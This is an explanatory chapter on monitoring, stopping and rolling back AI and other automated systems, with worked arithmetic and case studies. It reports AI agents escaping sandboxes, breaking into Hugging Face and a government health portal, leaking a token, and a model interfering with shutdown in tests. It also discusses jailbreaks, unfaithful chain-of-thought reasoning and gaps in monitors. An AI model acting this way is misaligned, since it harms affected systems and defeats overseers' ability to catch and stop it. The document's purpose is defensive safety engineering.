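An input monitor checks whether the system is still inside its operating domain, and it can be very simple. In the Toronto kidney trial, a check on the file format could have raised an alarm on the first day.

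Sequences of actions matter most for agents that work alone for a long time, so OpenAI gave its long-running model a monitor that follows the whole task.

Drift takes the longest to detect because the evidence often comes from outside the system. For example, a supplier may take six weeks to complain about a missing payment. Developers can also look for drift before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during training among the company's methods.

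Language models provide two further signals. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, including some by Anthropic, in which the written reasoning did not always reflect a model's actual goals. The other signal is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each token. A monitor using any signal can miss deliberate or subtle misbehaviour.

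### Handing control to a simpler system

In the simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time. A simple, verified monitor watches it and, when necessary, switches control to a simple, verified fallback.

Lui Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In the example, engineers have proved a slow program correct but can't prove the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change anything. A small verified checker then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

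A steering or braking command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the best one. But it is enough to check that the fallback could still keep the system safe after the command is carried out. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes between admissible states, which break no safety rule now, and recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on.

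Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the fallback is to brake at 8 metres per second squared. With speed *v* and braking *a*, the stopping distance is

*v*² / (2*a*) = 900 / 16 ≈ 56 metres.

At 50 metres the car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible but no longer recoverable. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 3 metres between checks and may be speeding up slightly. The monitor should therefore hand over at about 60 metres.

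This works only if the engineers have, in advance, a precise rule for what counts as unsafe and an accurate model of how the car moves. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 112 metres and the monitor acts far too late. The engineers also need a fallback that works from every state in which it might take over. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part must always run on time.

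One example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter jets, where the unverified controller is the human pilot. The software constantly calculates whether a fixed recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground. When it is almost too late, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the software with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

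### Why a language model seldom has such a fallback

A monitor for the hospital assistant can't calculate the last safe moment to intervene, because nobody can write "the doctor must not be misled" as a formula and no equation predicts what a doctor will do after reading a paragraph.

There is usually no simple program to take over either. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, which pilots had already relied on for over 25 years. The older laws can fly the plane, though less well. But no simple, verified program can do even a poor job of reading a three-hundred-page patient record and drafting an order.

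Refusing to answer is often a good enough fallback for a chatbot, but a refusal by the hospital assistant may leave a patient without medicine. The hospital can go back to having doctors write every order only if enough doctors are on duty and still know how.

Using another language model as the fallback is risky. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components often share design faults, so ordinary redundancy protects poorly against them. If both models were trained on similar text, the second may make the same mistake as the first.

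Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the fallback controller is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks must still determine where the aircraft will go, which is possible because aircraft obey known physics. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that newer designs are also constrained by the need to know which states the system can recover from.

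Parts of the design carry over to language models. Sha's examples include a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The hospital can't verify that the patient will use the button correctly, so the rest of the system has to stay safe whatever the patient does. A dose ceiling in ordinary code applies the same principle to the ordering assistant. For the invoice agent, a reasonable fallback is to hold a doubtful payment until an accountant looks at it, since most suppliers can wait a day.

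### Why most alarms are false

Without a calculated boundary, a monitor for a language model must rely on a classifier that is sometimes wrong. Because harmful actions are rare, most of its alarms will be false, as with an infection alarm in a hospital with few infected patients.

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours a day, the work of ten to eleven full-time reviewers.

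A second, more careful stage can check just the flagged actions. If it recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones reach a person. If the second stage costs 100 times as much per action as the first, it adds 10% to the total cost, because it sees only about 1,000 actions.

| Design | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right | Computing cost |
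|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0 |
| Two stages | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.1 |
| Two stages, with a more sensitive first stage | 8.9 | 100 | 8% | 2.0 |

Besides requiring more computing, the two-stage monitor misses about two harmful actions a day instead of one, because each stage misses some. In the last row, the company sets the first stage to catch 99% of harmful actions and accept 1% false alarms. That eliminates most of the additional misses, but it produces ten times as many false alarms and nearly doubles the computing required. The second stage also takes time, so the action either has to wait for the check or happens before the check is finished.

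These figures are correct only if the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. If both stages tend to misjudge the same harmless actions, the second might confirm 10% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, and 100 of them would reach a person.

Real rates may be as low as in the example. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a model review tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, or at most about one in 10,000, caused alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests. None caused an alert at the highest level. There may have been no serious incidents, or the monitor may not have recognised them.

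### Anthropic's classifiers

Some of the best published measurements concern chatbots and one kind of danger. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop people from extracting detailed instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question about such weapons.

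One monitoring system uses two classifiers, trained on examples that language models generated from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The list is called a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution used to train Claude. One classifier reads the user's message. The other scores the answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through a sentence.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded a model with classifiers, offering rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a practical product. An improved version refused over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing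 power.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the message classifier with one that reads the question and the answer together, then split the work into two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

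The table compares four versions. A serious attack is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
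| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

When Anthropic ran the final version silently on real traffic for a month, the probe passed only about 5.5% of it to the second stage, which greatly reduced the computation needed. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also helped, because their mistakes were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. This supports the assumption behind the two-stage arithmetic.

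The gain in security is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, the testers would have found about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 queries. They found one, but they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if nothing had improved.

A refusal rate as low as 0.05% may also frustrate some users, because it means 500 refusals in a million exchanges. If only ten of the million exchanges were dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals were mistaken, and many of those probably went to chemists or biologists. Sharma and colleagues had already found that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary ones.

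### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

Agents are harder to monitor than chats because the monitor has to track their tool use and actions over hours. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a stricter plan.

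Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the reasoning, the tool use and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, which means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. If a set of monitored tests uses €10 million of inference, monitoring adds about €2 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors.

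This is much more expensive than Anthropic's probe, but OpenAI's investigators look for many kinds of misbehaviour in long records of work, while Anthropic's classifiers look for one kind of content in a conversation.

Under the plan, OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. An alert suggesting that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

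The second limit is valuable because it makes a pause the default when nobody is sure. Without it, a tired engineer can leave an expensive training run going while colleagues discuss the evidence. The rule has drawbacks. A false alarm that takes 40 minutes to clear up will interrupt harmless work, and up to an hour may pass between the first sign of danger and the pause. That delay is acceptable for an agent that is slowly exploring a network but not for one that is deleting files.

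By October, OpenAI had extended the system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI accepts false alarms from the first layer so that it misses less, and also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer. In the million-action example, where the first stage misses one harmful action a day, the sample would include a missed action about every 20 days. That is too few to prevent much harm, but it lets the company estimate how much the first layer misses.

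OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A real escape in September 2026, which the monitors flagged within 15 minutes, is better evidence that they work, because the engineers had built the system with the July incident in mind.

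### Why monitoring has to be planned early

Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that in July OpenAI already had monitors for misbehaving agents but had not switched them on for the tests where the incident began. The company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. A better classifier would not have helped, because it would have received no data from those tests.

Developers need to plan logging early for the same reason. If the invoice agent records only the payments it makes, an investigator can't tell which document led to a wrong payment. Recording more afterwards helps only with future cases. Longer logs also contain more private information, so the hospital has to decide before release what it may store, for how long, and who may read it.

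Access to a model's internals depends on contracts and on how the system is built. A hospital that uses a model over the internet typically receives only text, so it can't run a probe on the model's activations. It would have to negotiate for the supplier to run one, which is easier before it signs the contract.

The F-16 shows how hard it can be to add a monitor to an existing machine. Newer versions of the jet needed only a software update to run Auto GCAS. Older ones had analogue flight computers with no software to modify, so engineers first had to design new processor cards, as Air Force Magazine reported. Two pilots died in late 2014 in the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent, just as the Air Force was beginning to install it.

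Training can also spoil a signal before the monitor exists. *CoT Monitoring*, by OpenAI's researchers, found that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good to a monitor improves its behaviour at first, but too much of this pressure makes the reasoning unreliable as evidence. The paper suggests accepting a "monitorability tax", which means giving up some improvement in behaviour to keep the reasoning readable. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) warns that changes in training methods, data or scale might also weaken the signal. Developers can also reward or penalise reasoning by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a case at OpenAI and argues that companies need working practices that catch such errors before they affect several models.

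Finally, someone needs the authority and the means to act. Mylius's analysis of an AI company included a security team that detects a leak but can't insist on a shutdown. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put its stop mechanism in the shared software that runs the models because it is hard to add one to scattered research programs that change every week.

### When people stop responding to alarms

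Alarm fatigue is people's tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six different warning systems against flying into the ground. They often warned too early, and annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off. According to the manager of the Air Force programme, whom Air Force Magazine interviewed, the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. (Some of the pilots who crashed were unconscious, and no warning could have helped them.)

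The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In tests, pilots wanted to pull up no later than about 1.5 seconds before their last chance to avoid the ground. The system waits until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. Hobbs and colleagues quote a pilot who thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

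Auto GCAS can wait this long because its designers know exactly what the recovery manoeuvre can do. Companies that monitor language models can't wait in the same way, so they have to reduce false alarms by other means, such as a second monitoring stage. OpenAI deliberately made the first monitor for its long-running model cautious, and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

Even a person who sees every alarm may provide little real oversight. If the company with 1,009 alarms a day employs three reviewers instead of ten, each alarm gets about 85 seconds. The reviewers will soon learn that 99 out of 100 alarms are false, and will quickly answer "false alarm". Uber's operator in Tempe likewise provided little protection in practice.

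A company can measure whether its reviewers are really checking. The hospital, for example, could add 20 invented wrong orders to the pharmacists' queue each month, with a software block to keep them from reaching patients. If the pharmacists stop 18 of them, their approval is some evidence that an order is right. If they stop only 5, the hospital should give them fewer orders to check or let the assistant do less.

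## Stopping, rolling back or changing a system

Even a correct alarm is useless if the system does its damage before anyone can stop it. A stop mechanism therefore has to meet this condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm.

Detection time runs from when the system first leaves its intended behaviour until the alarm. Decision time runs from the alarm until the order to stop. Stopping time runs from that order until the system reaches a safe state, which may be well after someone presses the stop button.

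Suppose the invoice agent starts paying a fraudster's account at two in the afternoon. The monitor raises an alarm after 5 minutes, an accountant takes 20 minutes to investigate, and blocking the agent takes 1 minute, for a total of 26 minutes. If the bank transfers money instantly, the first payment is gone within seconds, and a quicker accountant won't help. But if the bank holds payments to new accounts until five o'clock, the company has three hours to stop them. Designers can therefore meet the condition by delaying the harm or by responding faster, and delaying the harm is often cheaper.

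The condition also has to hold when staff are slow to respond. A company whose staff usually respond in 20 minutes but need four hours on a Sunday should plan for four hours.

### The incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the public internet from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the model, which was not supposed to have internet access, sent queries to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task.

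*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives a timeline from OpenAI's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

Other accounts of the same report differ slightly on when the alert came. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) puts it within 15 minutes, and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* at about 15. Both say a person took 3 minutes to respond and the stop came after a long delay.

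By Stan's figures, the model was online for about 162 minutes. Detection took only 12 of them, and most of the rest seems to have been spent deciding what to do. The automatic stop didn't happen, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Someone who expects a dangerous run to stop automatically may assume that a run that is still going isn't dangerous.

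A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That would have ended the run after about 42 minutes. But the rule applies to the highest-priority alerts, and this one may have ranked lower. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less severe than expected. In some, the model's failure to get the information it was trying to get had counted as a sign that it hadn't got out, although its requests had reached outside services.

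The September run was stopped before it did any known serious harm. With the new monitors, a stop might have come in time in July too, since in OpenAI's replay they gave more than 30 hours' warning of the break-in at Hugging Face. But some harms happen too quickly for a stop to prevent them. TechSpot mentions another OpenAI model that posted a researcher's access token, which works like a password, in a public collection of code. A stranger can copy a token within seconds, so the only good protection is to prevent the model from getting the token or reaching the public site.

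### What the 35-second halt shortens

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how OpenAI stops a research job. Each job gets an identification number when it starts and sends it with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room denies permission, and the model produces nothing more for that job. To handle the volume of requests, the system stores recent permissions for a short time, so a stopped job can keep running on an old permission for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

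The table compares the September incident with three versions of what might have happened with the new halt.

| | Detect | Decide | Stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 12 min | about 150 min, including the stop | (included) | about 162 min |
| New halt, same hesitation | 12 min | about 150 min | 35 s at most | about 163 min |
| New halt, staff follow the 30-minute rule | 12 min | 30 min | 35 s at most | about 43 min |
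| New halt, monitor gives the order itself | 12 min | almost none | 35 s at most | about 13 min |

The halt shortens only the time to stop. If staff had hesitated just as long, a faster switch would have made no noticeable difference.

OpenAI has separately tried to shorten the time it takes to decide on a stop. Its monitors can send a stop order directly to Control Room. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, under the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, a job also stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is the right remedy for September's delay, though an automatic stop was also supposed to work in September. Detection still takes as long as before, and a monitor that misses the problem won't send a stop order.

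The halt doesn't rely on the job to stop itself, so neither a bug in the researchers' code nor a job that ignores instructions can disable it. Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, as Futurism reported of OpenAI's older o1. OpenAI also continuously checks for inference engines that bypass Control Room, because the halt wouldn't stop a job running on one.

CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no count of jobs stopped by false alarms. The halt covers research, while OpenAI has other procedures for taking public services such as ChatGPT offline. The research program may keep running after the halt, but it gets no more output from the model. If an agent has already started an ordinary program that copies files, cutting off the model won't necessarily stop the copying. A full stop would also have to end the programs the agent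 started and cancel its passwords.

### Why stopping needs a safe state

If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject all requests that depend on it. Raj calls this "fail-closed". This is sensible for research, which can wait for repairs. A hospital that did the same with its ordering assistant could leave patients without medicine, so it has to design a different safe state.

Engineers who build machinery have long distinguished between ways of stopping. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories:

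- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts at once. The machine then coasts to a stop or relies on mechanical brakes.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A heavy spinning drum may stop much sooner this way, because the motor can brake it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on, for example so that a motor can go on holding a load.

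An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designers choose between them by assessing the risks. Releasing the emergency button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it deliberately.

The categories apply fairly well to AI agents. Cutting off a model's output mid-task resembles category 0. Letting the invoice agent finish its current payment, then withdrawing its access, resembles category 1. A pause that keeps the agent's access and its place in the task resembles category 2. Such a pause is convenient when the alarm may be false, but a poor choice if the agent may be doing harm.

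Stopping a system abruptly can itself cause problems. Suppose the invoice agent first sends a payment to the bank and then marks the invoice as paid. If it is stopped between the two steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after the restart. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, which ordinary software checks before any money leaves.

The hospital has a harder choice, because patients may miss their insulin or epilepsy medicine if stopping the assistant also cancels its orders, but some of those orders may be wrong if they stay active. A reasonable safe state might be one where the assistant places no new orders, existing ones continue for a few hours, and doctors receive a list of them with the most dangerous medicines at the top. This only works if enough doctors are available to review the list, so the hospital should include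 their review time when it works out how long a stop takes.

### The Cruise collision

For automated vehicles, the safe state is called the minimal risk condition. The engineering association SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. For a car with a failing sensor, this usually means pulling over. A car that stops in its lane may get hit from behind, and San Francisco's fire department complained about stopped robotaxis blocking its fire engines.

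On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph before it stopped again with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

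The software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. According to Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the driving system didn't recognise that she was there.

The car had therefore already reached the right safe state by stopping, and it left that state for the wrong one when it pulled over. Pulling over is a good general rule, and it probably prevented some crashes for Cruise. But the rule depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit. After a collision that the software can't explain, the car should usually stay still with its hazard lights on and call a person, even if it blocks a lane for a few minutes.

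California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation later that month. In November the company recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would remain stationary after a crash like this one. The change needed no new sensor, so, as with Uber's changes after Tempe, a thorough analysis of the stopping manoeuvre could probably have led to the same rule earlier, though the scenario is much easier to think of afterwards.

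### Restarting after a pause

Restarting a stopped system can cause harm because the world has changed in the meantime. In a service failure that OpenAI described, an automatic safeguard had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models. Meanwhile, other software kept adding changes to the queue, based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many inference engines out of service. Engineers had to reassign the computers by hand.

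The invoice agent could do the same after being switched off for three days, sending 400 waiting payments within a minute, including some that accountants had already made. The company should discard the queue or check it again, then let the agent restart with a few payments at a time. The hospital needs an even stricter rule, because an order that was right when it was placed may be dangerous two days later.

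### Updates and rollback

Often the system doesn't need to stay off, and its operators want to change it or roll it back. Rollback means returning a deployed system to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o when it withdrew the sycophantic update. To roll back reliably, operators have to know exactly what the earlier version consisted of.

A version of the hospital assistant includes the language model, its written instructions, the tools it can use, the list of drug conflicts and the thresholds of its monitors. The hospital needs to record and restore these parts together, because restoring the old model but keeping the new instructions creates a combination that nobody has tested. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital also needs a contract that keeps the old model available. Otherwise, the supplier may retire it before the fault in the new one appears.

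Rollback can be very fast when the old version is still running. OpenAI describes a change that sent too much traffic to one group of servers and overloaded them. Engineers returned the traffic to the standard servers at 5:18 p.m., and the service was back to normal by about 5:19. Finding the problem took more work than switching the traffic back. OpenAI said it would limit how much traffic a staged update can move at once, which reduces the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it.

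Rollback fails if the update breaks the tools engineers need to carry it out. In another incident that OpenAI describes, a routine operating system update cut servers off from the network. The engineers had no emergency tools for restoring the connection quickly, so they began to reinstall the software on the affected machines in bulk, and the outage lasted longer. A carmaker that sends updates by mobile network faces the same danger if an update can disable the car's modem. It should keep a copy of the old software in the car and have the car return to it automatically if the new version doesn't start properly.

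Restoring the old software doesn't reverse what the new version has done. If a faulty update placed 200 wrong medication orders, someone still has to find and cancel them. Restoring the old version also brings back its faults, including any security hole that the update closed.

### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stock trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software update. Its trading software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but the incident shows how a rollback can go wrong. The details come from an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

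Knight was adding a function for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code replaced an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the old function's flag, a setting in each incoming order that tells the software which function to run. In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

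When the market opened, orders with the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on the old function, which broke each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The function should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and hadn't retested the function, so it kept sending orders. The firm made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

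Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now triggered the old code on those servers too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

The engineers rolled back the software but left the orders going into it unchanged. They assumed the new code was causing the trouble, a natural guess on the morning of an update. A better first step would have been to cut the servers off from the market and look for the cause afterwards. Knight would have lost some business, but it was already losing about $10 million a minute.

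Knight also missed a warning. Its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the disabled function, starting at about eight o'clock, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. If the firm counted a $50 million loss as serious harm, it had about five minutes after the market opened to detect the fault, decide what to do and stop the system. People can't reliably do that if they have to find the cause first. A limit on the firm's total position that automatically blocked further orders could have stopped the trading in time without anyone knowing the cause.

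Knight needed a rescue by investors within days. A year later it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical AI may want to change it regularly, because a model trained on old images slowly gets worse as new scanners come into use and patients change. Regulators have good reason to review each change, since changes after commissioning caused seven of the 34 control-system failures that the HSE analysed. But if every update needed a new application, manufacturers might leave outdated models in use to avoid the paperwork.

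The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application each time. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

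The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, covering the data, retraining, the tests an update must pass and how it will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they may affect one another. The device has to keep its intended use, so a manufacturer can't turn a tool for reading mammograms into one for reading brain scans.

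Adjusting an alert threshold is a good candidate for advance permission. In the silent trial of Google's mammogram system in London, the system would have recalled far too many women at the old thresholds. The manufacturer of a similar product in the United States could ask for permission to adjust the threshold at each hospital within stated limits. It would have to show on local images that the product still caught enough cancers.

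A plan covers only the changes that the manufacturer foresaw, so it suits adjusting thresholds and retraining much better than replacing an entire language model. A new model may differ from the old one in many ways that nobody can list beforehand. Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows each update to reduce the share of cancers detected by up to one percentage point. After ten updates, a product that detected 90% of cancers might detect only 80%, although each update passed its test. The manufacturer should therefore also compare every update with the version that the FDA first authorised.

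### Copies that nobody can recall

All these methods require control over the running system, which a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Anyone can download it in about 19 minutes over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second. They can then run it on their own computer without asking the developer for permission, and copy it for others.

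The developer can delete the original file, change the licence or sue people who break it. It can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The time to stop in the timing condition is then effectively unlimited, so faster detection doesn't help. The same applies if a thief copies the weights of a model that the developer never meant to publish.

Publishing a model's weights gives the people who depend on it more control. A hospital with its own copy can keep a version that works for as long as it likes, because no supplier can replace it. It can also stop or roll back that copy at any time. But the developer can't stop or roll back other people's copies, so any safeguard against dangerous uses has to be in the model before publication. For models with published weights, leaving hazardous text out of the pretraining data is more promising than most other safeguards, because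 further training doesn't easily undo it.

### Automatic and human stops

People are slow to decide, as OpenAI's September incident and Knight's 45-minute failure show. Software can decide almost instantly, but it also acts on false alarms. Whether people or software should decide depends on how many alarms are correct and how much harm a mistaken stop does.

Let *q* be the share of alarms that are right, *D* the extra harm that occurs while a person decides, and *C* the cost of a mistaken stop. If a person would always make the right decision in the end, an automatic stop is better when

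*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

Suppose 1% of the invoice agent's alarms are right, and a wrong payment costs €2,000 if nobody stops it in time. Holding a harmless payment costs €5 of an accountant's time. Automatic holds would then save an average of €20 per alarm and cost about €5, so they are worthwhile. Shutting down the whole agent for a day costs €3,000. Automatic shutdowns would also save an average of €20 per alarm, but shutdowns caused by false alarms would cost an average of €2,970. An alarm can therefore justify holding a payment automatically even if a person should decide whether to shut down the agent.

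More accurate alarms make automatic shutdown easier to justify. If a second monitoring stage raises the share of correct alarms to 45%, shutdown saves €900 per alarm and costs €1,650. That is still too expensive, but shutdown becomes the better choice once the possible loss exceeds about €3,700.

The formula makes human decisions look better than they are, because people also make mistakes and may ignore an alarm after too many false ones. It also treats a mistaken stop as only an expense. For the hospital assistant, an unnecessary shutdown at night could injure patients, so *C* may be as serious as *D*. The hospital could block individual orders automatically and let a doctor decide whether to shut down the whole system.

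A deadline like OpenAI's 30 minutes is another good compromise, but its length should depend on how quickly harm can occur. At Knight, a 30-minute deadline would have allowed losses of about $300 million.

A pause should be easier to order than a permanent shutdown. An engineer who can save the model's progress and resume an hour later will hesitate much less to stop training than one who has to throw away three weeks of it. Saving progress frequently is therefore a safety measure, although most engineers do it for other reasons.

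### Proposals to require kill switches

Stan describes three of the kill-switch rules that politicians in the United States proposed in 2026. In July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave the switch with the companies. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that directs officials to work towards a shutdown mechanism for the most capable models, with regular checks that it works.

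Government officials would usually decide more slowly than the company, because they first have to hear about the problem, understand it and agree on an order. OpenAI's own staff, who had the alert in front of them, took two and a half hours. Mediafax reports that in another case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government after another 30 days, on 10 September. A government-controlled switch would have made no difference during those 84 days, because nobody in the government knew there was a reason to use it. A duty to report incidents quickly would have helped more.

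A shutdown switch controlled by the government is more useful when the company knows about the danger and doesn't want to stop. A company that loses millions of dollars for every day offline has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, and under Kennedy's bill that company would control the switch. The Lieu and Moran bill handles this problem better, but it also gives one official a lot of power over services that millions of people use.

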